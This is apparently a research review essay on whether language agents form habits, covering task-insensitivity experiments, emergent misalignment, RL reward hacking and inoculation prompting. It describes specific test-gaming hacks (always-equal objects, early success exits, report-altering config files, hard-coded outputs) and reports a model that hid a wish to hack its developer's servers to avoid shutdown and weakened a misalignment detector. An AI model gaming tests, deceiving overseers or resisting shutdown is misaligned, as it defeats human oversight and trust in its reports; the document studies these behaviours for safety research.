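In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from recorded sessions in three text-based simulations: ALFWorld, where an agent moves objects around a house; ScienceWorld, where it does elementary science experiments; and WebShop, where it shops online. They replaced every copy of the task with "xxxx" but kept the earlier actions and their results, the current observation and the available actions. They then asked five models to write down their analysis and either act or ask the user a question, and collected ten responses from each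 model at every moment.

All five models often acted without a task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 81.3% of responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did so more than 90% of the time in all three.

The models acted more often when the context suggested a next step. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe has an obvious next step, while one that has only picked up the phone still has to choose where to go. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses where the context suggested a step and 28.9% where a choice was open. The figures were 60.2% and 1.8% in ScienceWorld, but 100% and 89.2% in WebShop. The larger contrasts in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are less secure because those groupings were exploratory and people reviewed them afterwards, whereas Liu and colleagues fixed the WebShop groups before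 collecting any responses.

Some models wrote that the task was missing and acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in WebShop and acknowledged the missing task in 920 of them. A judge model decided that all 920 depended on goal details the agent didn't have. In one session, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated a goal, reasoned that its own earlier click on "grey" probably reflected what the user wanted, and bought curtains. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely mentioned the missing task, but its analysis was typically only about 100 characters long, so this shows little about whether it had recognised that the task was missing.

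An agent that acts without a task can still be making a reasonable guess. A person holding a phone in front of a closed safe, with no instructions, might well open it, and opening it does no harm. When Qwen3-8B acknowledged the missing task in ALFWorld, only 48% of its actions depended on the missing details. The rest suited several possible goals or gathered information.

In a further experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol usually guessed instead of asking for clarification, even when the task description lacked information it needed. Liu and colleagues damaged the descriptions instead of deleting them, and let agents play whole episodes with the option of asking questions. In ALFWorld, "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6 Sol never asked a question, yet it succeeded in 90.0% of episodes, compared with 94.7% when it had the full task. In ScienceWorld, the damage could remove the rule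 for which box an object belonged in. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%, and it asked for the missing information in only 21.3% of episodes. It asked nothing in 59 of the 62 episodes that it failed with the damaged description but had completed with the full task.

### The old action under a new task

An action that contradicts a clear task can't be explained as a reasonable guess. To test for such actions, Liu and colleagues gave models a complete new task for which the next action in the recorded session was wrong. In one case, an agent stands at a drawer holding a phone. In the recorded session it puts the phone in the drawer, but the new task is to put two phones in the safe. The researchers built 458 such cases and replayed them in the simulations to check that the new goals were achievable.

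They tested seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, before and during fine-tuning on recorded sessions. Before training, the models took the old action in at most 10% of responses. After 800 updates, the rate in ALFWorld had risen from 0.6% to 14.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 2.6% to 42.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. It rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and simulation. In all but one combination, the trained models still avoided the old action in most responses.

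Imitation can produce this effect because a model can predict a recorded purchase either by comparing the product with the task or by checking whether every option on the page has been selected. Both methods make the same predictions in the recorded sessions, so the training data do not favour the one that uses the task.

The models' attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, support this explanation. When Liu and colleagues ran the same 500 examples from each simulation through successive versions of the models, the weight on the task generally fell and the weight on the current observation rose. This is weaker evidence than the change in behaviour, because a model can get information about the task from later tokens without attending to the task directly.

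More varied training did not prevent the effect. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on all three simulations together, its rate of old actions in ALFWorld still rose from 0.6% to 7.2%. They also tried demonstrations that restated the task before every action. The model learned to do this, but the old actions still became more frequent as training went on. In the case with the drawer, it correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe and then put the phone in the drawer. What an agent writes about a task doesn't necessarily control what it does next, which helps explain how Claude Opus 4 could call its own code a hack and still submit it.

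Most of this evidence comes from models trained by imitation. Liu and colleagues ran only one RL test, on Qwen3-4B with GRPO. After 200 updates, the model's rate of old actions rose from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld, from 0.5% to 2.6% in ScienceWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop. Fine-tuning had slightly lowered the same model's rate in WebShop, so RL can produce the effect where imitation doesn't. But this is one small model, and the result may not hold for agents that had far more RL on far more varied tasks.

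Liu and colleagues also propose a training penalty to keep a model sensitive to its task. For each recorded response, they compute two losses, L(own) under the original task and L(other) under a similar but different one. Each loss is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, so a high value means that the model finds the response unlikely. The ratio of the losses shows how much the task matters to the prediction:

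ρ = L(other) / L(own)

penalty = λ · max( 0, log ρ₀ − log ρ )

Here ρ₀ is the ratio before fine-tuning, and λ, set at 0.3, controls the strength of the penalty. Suppose a response starts with losses of 3.0 under the other task and 2.0 under its own, so ρ₀ is 1.5. Training then reduces the losses to 0.6 and 0.5, and the ratio falls to 1.2. The model now predicts the response almost as well under the other task as under its own, and the penalty is about 0.07. If the ratio had stayed at 1.5 or risen, there would be no penalty.

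With this penalty, Qwen3-8B repeated old actions less often than after ordinary fine-tuning, and its average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. Choosing the other task at random brought little benefit, perhaps because the recorded response was already unlikely under an unrelated task. In the RL experiment, a related method reduced the final rate of old actions in WebShop from 34.8% to 28.4%, still almost three times the rate before training.

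### Several goals for one situation

Another remedy is to change the examples so that the context alone no longer determines the right action. If every session that reaches a shop's checkout page ends in a purchase, a model can learn to place the order whenever it sees that page. No rule based on the page alone can be right for every user if some want to revise their selection and need to return to the cart.

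In *EVOKE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test and train a model. Their test has 812 pairs of goals from ALFWorld games that the model had not seen in training. The goals in a pair share a situation, history and set of available actions, but no action that helps with one goal helps with the other. A model solves a pair only if it ranks a correct action highest when given each goal.

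Guo and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on 16,247 steps from successful sessions. It solved 19.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.3% for random choice. In more than half of its wrong decisions, it chose an action that was right for the other goal. They call these habitual errors, although an error can count as habitual even if training never rewarded that action in that situation.

For further training, they collected 767 situations that the model had reached in its own games and gave each about two goals on average. They tried out candidate actions in the simulation, and a larger model judged from the results which ones helped with each goal. Training then ranked the helpful actions above the others, mainly by minimising this loss:

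loss = −log( Σ over helpful actions of e^r / Σ over all compared actions of e^r )

Here r is the average log-probability of the tokens in an action. The loss falls when helpful actions become more likely relative to the others, which were mostly wrong actions that the model itself favoured. Imitation raises the probability of the right action but does not specifically target the wrong one that the model favours.

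The table separates the effect of extra goals from the effect of ranking. Some of its values were calculated from differences that Guo and colleagues report.

| Training | Pairs solved | Decisions right for the other goal | Success in new games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sessions only | 19.5% | 23.3% | 60.4% |
| Then ranking, original goals only | 24.4% | 13.3% | 85.9% |
| Then imitation, several goals | 43.6% | 10.7% | 84.3% |
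| Then ranking, several goals | 46.8% | 6.4% | 91.8% |

Most of the improvement on the pairs came from the extra goals. Ranking with only the original goals greatly reduced habitual errors, but the share of correct decisions stayed at 55.4%. The model made other errors instead, so having fewer habitual errors doesn't by itself show that a model follows its goal. Even the best version failed more than half of the pairs.

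Guo and colleagues also tested whether the model lacked information about what its actions would do. They trained simple classifiers to predict the consequences of an action, such as whether an object would end up hot or in the right container, from the model's internal activity before the action took place. With the original Qwen2.5-3B, the classifiers were at least 97.7% accurate, even when the same command had different results. For two of these consequences, they also tested an untrained network of the same design, and accuracy was only 65% to 68%. The information was therefore present before any training on ALFWorld, which makes missing information a less likely cause of the errors, though these results don't show that the model could have used it.

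If the same holds for coding agents, developers could reduce special-casing by pairing the same failing test with different requests. One user might ask the agent to repair the program, while another asks whether the test is correct. An agent that always makes the failing test pass would fail the second request. It is uncertain how well the method would transfer, because these analyses used a small model that chose from a list of short commands in a simulated house.

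### Instructions that go against training

A simpler way to set the goal against the cue is to ask a model for the opposite of what it learned in training. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,012 questions in English and Chinese. The questions call for code without comments, advice without lists or paragraphs, deliberate spelling mistakes and wrong answers to easy questions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 75.7% in English.

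Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to "cognitive inertia", but the scores vary too much for a single general tendency to explain them. All the models did fairly well when asked for code without comments, scoring 62% to 86% in English, so commenting code looks more like a default that a clear instruction can override than a stubborn habit. On unusual formatting, GPT-5 scored 73% and one Qwen3 model 16%. Some of the low scores may reflect difficulty, since answering exactly five of ten questions wrongly requires careful counting. The researchers also inferred the conventions from their own experience of preparing training data, and did not examine each model's training data.

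Reasoning before answering usually helped. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 49.2% in English, compared with 30.4% for the ordinary version. But it did worse on questions with a hidden flaw, scoring 11% compared with 27%. In one question, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to give the total for 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so a good response points out the mistake.

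Reasoning can also lead a model back to a familiar solution, as Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They altered 164 mathematical problems and puzzles so that the usual method no longer applied. One puzzle resembles a famous problem about breeding rabbits, but its rabbits are "permanently infertile". A reasoning model treated them as temporarily infertile and calculated how fast they would multiply.

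Jang and colleagues separated stubbornness from misreading by calculating accuracy only for attempts whose early reasoning reflected the altered conditions. On competition problems, 82% of attempts by the reasoning model QwQ-32B met this criterion, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. Among those attempts, however, QwQ-32B got 49% right and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 59%. The margins of error are about seven points each, so the difference is only suggestive, though a second set of problems showed a similar gap. These errors resemble those of Luchins's volunteers with the water jars more than those of an overtrained rat, because finding the answer is still the goal.

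These experiments tested models from 2025, and newer ones may follow unusual instructions better. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can still fail when its instructions conflict. The model may overlook an instruction, or misjudge which one takes priority. It may also reach the right decision in its reasoning but fail to carry it out in its answer or tool call, which the paper calls a response realization failure. The phone-in-the-drawer case resembles this last failure, although restating a task is not quite the same as deciding what to do about it. Only the last failure suggests a habit, since the other two can arise from poor reading or poor judgement.

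### What would count as a habit in a machine?

None of these experiments makes an outcome worthless. When the task changes, the new words can also act as a cue. A model that had learned to go to the safe whenever it is holding a phone and the task mentions a safe would pass Liu and colleagues' test by reflex. A model that fails may have neglected the task description, which is different from continuing to work for an outcome it has learned is worthless.

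Schulz and Scheuber sketch a devaluation experiment for AI agents. Researchers would use rewards to train an agent to give certain responses to certain cues. They would train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length. They would then make one outcome worthless, either by telling the agent that it is or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change. Both copies would then be tested without feedback, as in the experiments with rats.

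The experiment is meant to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people, excessive habit and weak control by goals. If the cause is habit, only the copy with long training should keep responding, and it should still predict correctly which response earns which outcome. Disabling the network's cue-to-response pathway should make that copy sensitive to the outcome again. If the cause is weak control by goals, both copies should keep responding and predict the outcomes poorly, and disabling the pathway should not restore sensitivity to the outcome.

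Disabling the pathway is the most informative step. The other signs could be what Schulz and Scheuber call extrapolation from text, because the model was trained on text about how people with habits behave. The disabled agent receives the same input as before, so a change in its behaviour can't come from a change in input. But researchers can do this only if they find a separate pathway for the habit, and a language model may not have one.

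Schulz and Scheuber propose two further checks for extrapolation. One applies when the cause of a behaviour is text that the model has just read. Researchers show the same text to models from other developers and ask them to predict the result. If those models predict it correctly, the experiment can't distinguish a human-like process from a continuation of the text. Schulz and Scheuber applied this check to a study in which GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers predicted both changes, so the study can't make that distinction.

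When a behaviour comes from training, researchers can test whether reading about the training is enough to produce it. They take the model as it was before the training and put the training examples, or a description of them, in its context. If this "told copy" behaves like the trained model, reading was enough. If it doesn't, and researchers have shown that it can use such descriptions in another task, the training added something more. The training may still have brought out a character the model had already learned from text. To test for that, researchers could tell a copy without the training to play the character and see whether it behaves the same way.

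Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. Most compared the machine with an identical copy that had not had the experience, but no study of a text-trained model ruled out extrapolation. The experiments on changed tasks have the same gap. Liu and colleagues compared the same models before and after training, so we know that training made the old actions more frequent, but they did not test a copy that was told about the training instead of undergoing it.

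We can call an agent's searching a habit if the agent keeps searching whenever a certain cue appears, even when it has registered that searching is now useless. This is enough to explain a tic, and it doesn't require the agent to share a process with people. A shared process matters when we borrow further predictions from human psychology, such as the prediction that an if-then plan will work better than a general request.

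Researchers could run a similar test on special-casing. They would train one copy of a coding agent briefly and another at length on tasks where the reward depends on passing the visible tests. They would then tell both copies that the tests are out of date and that nobody will run them, and check that both had understood by asking which results still count. If only the copy trained longer kept writing special cases for those tests, that would be good evidence of habit. If both stopped, the special cases had probably served the goal of passing.

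## Does training in a bad habit change the whole character?

If an agent special-cases tests out of habit, it should be as honest as before when giving medical advice, because nothing in that conversation resembles a failing test. If it special-cases them because the Assistant persona has become dishonest, some of that dishonesty should show up in the advice too. Since 2025, researchers have trained models in one narrow bad behaviour and then looked for others. Their results are the strongest evidence for the persona account.

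### From insecure code to threats

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes that the user had not asked for. The model then sometimes answered questions unrelated to code by expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. Models trained on secure code did not do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

The effect appears in a minority of answers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

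Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described confronting the person with a gun. GPT-4o also became misaligned. Only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others did so in one.

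The misalignment also came late. In the affected runs, the models had learned on average 93% of the insecure coding skill before they became measurably more misaligned than models trained on secure code. A model can therefore acquire a bad habit with little visible change in its character. This is hard to explain under the persona account if every example counts as evidence about the Assistant's character, because malice should then rise along with the skill. Defenders can answer that it takes many examples to bring out a very unlikely character, and that the tests could have missed a small early rise in malice.

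### Learning to hack during RL

Those models copied bad code from examples. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect in a model that had been rewarded for its own cheating. They trained it with RL in coding environments from the company's production training, where it could cheat in three ways. It could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. It could also quit the program early with the code that signals success, or add a settings file that changes how the testing software reports its results. The researchers either described these hacks in the prompt or first trained the model on invented documents about them.

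After the model learned to cheat, it also became worse in other ways. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it considered harmful goals and cooperated with imagined bad actors. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down, so it claimed to want to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

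Two comparisons suggest that the hacking caused the misalignment. Training on the documents alone did not make the model more misaligned, and preventing the hacks during RL prevented the misalignment.

After further training on human preferences, the model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned when programming. If it had a single dishonest character, it should have been dishonest in both settings. It might have learned to play a different character in each, as in the router view, but it would show the same pattern if it had learned misaligned responses to the cues of a coding session.

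Other experiments used hacks closer to special-casing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that altered, skipped or hard-coded tests caused some misaligned behaviour. In the same paper, a version of OpenAI's o3-mini learned to hack tests during RL. Its score on a test of deception involving tools rose during training, while a comparison model's score fell.

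*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) fine-tuned models on short conversations in which an assistant games a stated measure of success, often on tasks unrelated to computers. Some of the models became misaligned in other ways, although the conversations contained nothing harmful. The effect again depended on the model, and Schreiber and Goldstein note that it was weak or absent in two Qwen3 models.

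In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues describe a more recent Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus. The version they started from, which had not yet learned to reward hack, never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. They consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind such incidents.

### Hacking without a change of character

Attempts to reproduce the RL finding with open models have given mixed results. In March 2026, one team published a close copy of MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, using Olmo and GPT-OSS models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Many of the models learned to hack, but few became consistently misaligned. In runs where the model learned to hack after training on invented documents, the average misalignment rate was between 6% and 13%. Most of that came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where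 rates ranged from 15% to 65%. In two of the models, training on the documents raised misalignment before any RL, which did not happen in Anthropic's original study.

Another team trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of coding tasks using only RL, and let them discover hacks without documents or hints. Both learned to cheat, and they also cheated more often than before on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet neither model became more misaligned on the six tests from Anthropic's study. Both were capable of becoming misaligned, since they did when the team fine-tuned them on insecure code.

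Kimi's most common hack was to hard-code the expected outputs, so this is the most direct evidence about ordinary special-casing. The behaviour spread only to tasks that resembled the training, as we would expect of a skill or a reinforcement history. The team thinks the models learned a set of tricks. But Kimi was hard to train, and longer or better-tuned training might have changed it more.

A reader suggested that the persona account could still be right because text about coding agents that hack tests but are otherwise harmless is now common. A model that learns to hack tests may therefore become more like those agents than like a villain. This explanation is plausible, and researchers could test it by removing such text from the pre-training data. If it is right, the persona account no longer predicts that a model that learns to special-case tests will become malicious.

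Special-casing in deployed agents is therefore weak evidence of a bad character. In Anthropic's study, the models hacked the testing software and left the real problem unsolved, while an agent that writes "special case for leap year test" has tried to fix the code and labelled what it did. The study shows that rewarded cheating can spread to other behaviour, but in later results it did not always do so.

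### The same response with permission

In inoculation prompting, developers leave the bad response in the training data but change the prompt so that it asks for or permits that response. They then use the model with ordinary prompts. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praising a child for real bullying teaches the child to bully. On the persona account, insecure code written on request is evidence of obedience but little evidence of malice.

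Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small base model, Qwen 2-7B, on programming problems whose solutions all hard-coded the answer to the visible test (special-casing). When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only that test, the model later hard-coded less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. With two of the four prompts they tried, it solved more problems than it had before training. It presumably learned to follow instructions and write valid code from the hard-coded solutions.

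In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used a single sentence, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three kinds of training data that cause emergent misalignment, and it greatly reduced the misalignment in all three. Schreiber and Goldstein report that inoculation lowered the misalignment rate on GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found the same pattern in RL. Prompts that allowed hacking greatly reduced misalignment, while prompts that strictly forbade hacking greatly increased it. A model that hacks against orders is learning to disobey as well as to hack. The Decoder reports that Anthropic now uses permissive prompts when training Claude, as a safeguard against hacks that nobody notices.

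The RL results have been harder to reproduce than the fine-tuning results. In the March 2026 replication of Anthropic's experiment, average misalignment was highest when the prompt asked the model to hack, though the rates were low and uncertain. The team that trained Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B also took a model that had already learned to hack and told it that hacking was profoundly unsafe and unacceptable. The model hacked less for a while, then returned to its old rate without becoming more misaligned.

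### Can a change of cue explain it?

A habit account can explain inoculation without appealing to character. If every hard-coded answer in training follows a request for hard-coding, that request becomes part of the cue. Ordinary prompts lack that request, so they trigger hard-coding less often.

The simplest form of this explanation fails because it implies that any distinctive prompt should work, but the prompt has to describe the behaviour. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, did much worse than requests to hack. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo closely matching a successful prompt, but without the mention of faulty code, did not reduce misalignment.

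The habit account can allow for this if learning depends on surprise. The push from fine-tuning is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the probability that the model already gives to the response, so expected responses get a weaker push. If a model hard-codes an answer 1% of the time after an ordinary request and 60% of the time after a request for hard-coding, each example pushes with a strength of 0.99 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. The second therefore changes the model's general behaviour less. Tan and colleagues propose a similar explanation. To test it, they trained a model to answer in Spanish whenever the prompt said "You are Bob". That sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, which it could not have done before. A matching experiment with "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect.

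Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. But none of their prompts got Qwen 2 to hard-code before training, and the prompts still inoculated it. The prompts may have made hard-coding more likely, but still too rare to appear in the samples.

The strongest evidence that an inoculation prompt acts as a cue comes from the prompts that bring the behaviour back. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could make an inoculated model misaligned again. If the prompt worked by describing a character, this one should have made the model act like a careful programmer. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used inoculation prompts that contained an invented word. Results varied widely between runs, but misalignment often returned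 even when a prompt negated the original statement, so the model had learned to respond to the word more than to its meaning.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests that the cue may be the model's internal state. The prompts that brought an inoculated behaviour back most strongly were those that put the model into a state close to its state during training. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The result comes from two behaviours and one family of models, and it is a correlation, so the internal state may not be what triggers the behaviour.

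One finding still supports the character explanation. Tan and colleagues inoculated models by including the sentence about an evil assistant while training them on insecure code. Under ordinary prompts, the models still wrote insecure code, but the broad misalignment that the sentence described had mostly gone. If the change of cue alone explained this, the insecure coding should have faded too, because the models had learned it with the same sentence present.

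Wichers and colleagues saw a similar split between a tic, gushing praise, and a trait, sycophancy. They trained a small model on conversations in which it praised the user for a correct answer, and it learned to agree with wrong answers too. Inoculation prompts that asked for praise reduced the praise but mostly failed to reduce the agreement. Prompts that said the user was right mostly reduced the agreement. The two habits needed different inoculation prompts, even though they look like parts of one character.

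Both accounts therefore seem to describe part of what happens. The content of the prompt affects what a model learns from an example, as the persona account predicts, but the behaviour returns in a way that looks more like a response to a cue.

### Traces inside the model

If training changes a model's character, we might find that character in the model's internal activity. Researchers can break this activity into thousands of components, called features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Marks and colleagues describe how Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o models with emergent misalignment and found a feature, which they named the "toxic persona", that was more active in the misaligned models. Artificially strengthening it made a model more misaligned, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. In pre-training text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally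 questionable characters.

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found comparable directions, which they called persona vectors, in a model's activity for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. Both prompts and training data moved the model along these directions. This is good evidence that training can draw on characters already present in the model, because the features existed before that training and changing them changes the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues for the same conclusion. However, Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make the persona account look better supported than it is.

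Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Training and test prompts that produced overlapping activity also tended to shift in similar ways. Misalignment may therefore spread furthest to questions that the model already represents much like the training examples, whether or not a character is involved.

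These studies used harmful or suspicious training data, so it is still unclear whether a harmless tic changes such features. The closest evidence concerns style. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Arnold and Lörch in which changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour during this kind of fine-tuning. Alignment got worse only after changes in style and persona had peaked. A model could therefore pick up a new way of talking well before it became hostile. Researchers could test the effect of a harmless tic directly by training a model to rename variables unasked, then measuring the toxic persona feature and the sycophancy vector.

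### Could the theory have explained the opposite?

One reader argued that the persona account could also have explained a harmless result, pointing out that many ordinary programmers leave databases open to attack or give every user access to a file just to make an error go away. Marks replied that the training examples are stranger than that.

In these examples, the user supplies a nearly finished program with a gap, and the few lines the assistant adds always contain a vulnerability. He estimated that about a sixth of the examples give everyone full access to a file for no reason. Another example, from an app for medical patients, loads data with a function whose manual warns against using it on untrusted input. He also said that emergent misalignment had helped persuade him and others of the persona view, so he had not gone looking for evidence to fit that view.

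His main answer is that training need only make malice more likely than before, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the model starts with a 0.1% probability that the programmer is malicious, and that a malicious programmer would leave a security hole in half of these gaps, compared with 2% for everyone else. One example with a hole raises the probability of malice to 2.4%, about 24 times what it was, although the programmer is still almost certainly just careless.

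But the same calculation is also a problem for Marks. A second example raises the share to 38% and a third to 94%, so thousands of examples should leave hardly any doubt, yet misaligned answers remain a minority. We can repair the prediction by adding a character who always writes insecure code but is otherwise decent, or by supposing that villains often give polite answers. Both repairs are reasonable, but neither was fixed in advance. The predicted size of the effect depends on which we choose, so the theory predicts the direction of the change much better than its size.

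It also did not predict that only some models would change. The reader asked for surprising predictions made before the result is known, and supporters could now make one about harmless tics.

### The missing comparison

A fair test would train one copy of a model in a morally loaded tic and another in a neutral one, then measure how far each spreads. Special-casing and unrequested renaming would suit coding agents. Each copy needs a control trained on the same tasks without the tic, so that we can calculate:

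spread = average change in untrained traits / change in the trained behaviour

The spread is the average change in the other traits divided by the change in the trained habit, with both changes measured against the control. If renaming rises by 60 percentage points and the other traits change by an average of 0.6 points, the spread is 0.01. If special-casing also rises by 60 points but the other traits change by an average of 6, the spread is 0.1.

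Existing experiments already use parts of this design. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs each kind of harmful training data with a matched harmless control and measures eight kinds of misalignment separately. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) includes neutral traits, such as writing in capital letters or in poetic prose, and a loaded one, sycophancy.

Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, after learning to answer maths questions in capitalised Spanish, also used it in ordinary conversation. A neutral tic can therefore spread to many situations without any sign that the model's honesty has changed. Tests should check whether other traits have changed, as well as whether the habit appears in other tasks.

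Tan and colleagues also found that training a model on a trait can cause misalignment even if the trait isn't immoral. They fine-tuned a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned in other ways. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. They suggest that the model perceived some ill intent in the odd answers, perhaps because people who claim such tastes online are often being provocative. But any sufficiently unusual training may also disturb a model's good behaviour.

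The two tics should therefore be equally unlikely under the original model, and the untrained traits measured should include diligence as well as dishonesty. The persona account predicts that training in special-casing will make the model more deceptive in conversations unrelated to code, while training in renaming will make it fussier, with longer documentation and more unrequested advice, but no less honest. If both tics spread to other coding tasks and leave every other trait alone, habit or reinforcement history would be the better explanation. If both make the model more deceptive, the effect depends more on how unlikely the trained behaviour was than on the character it suggests.
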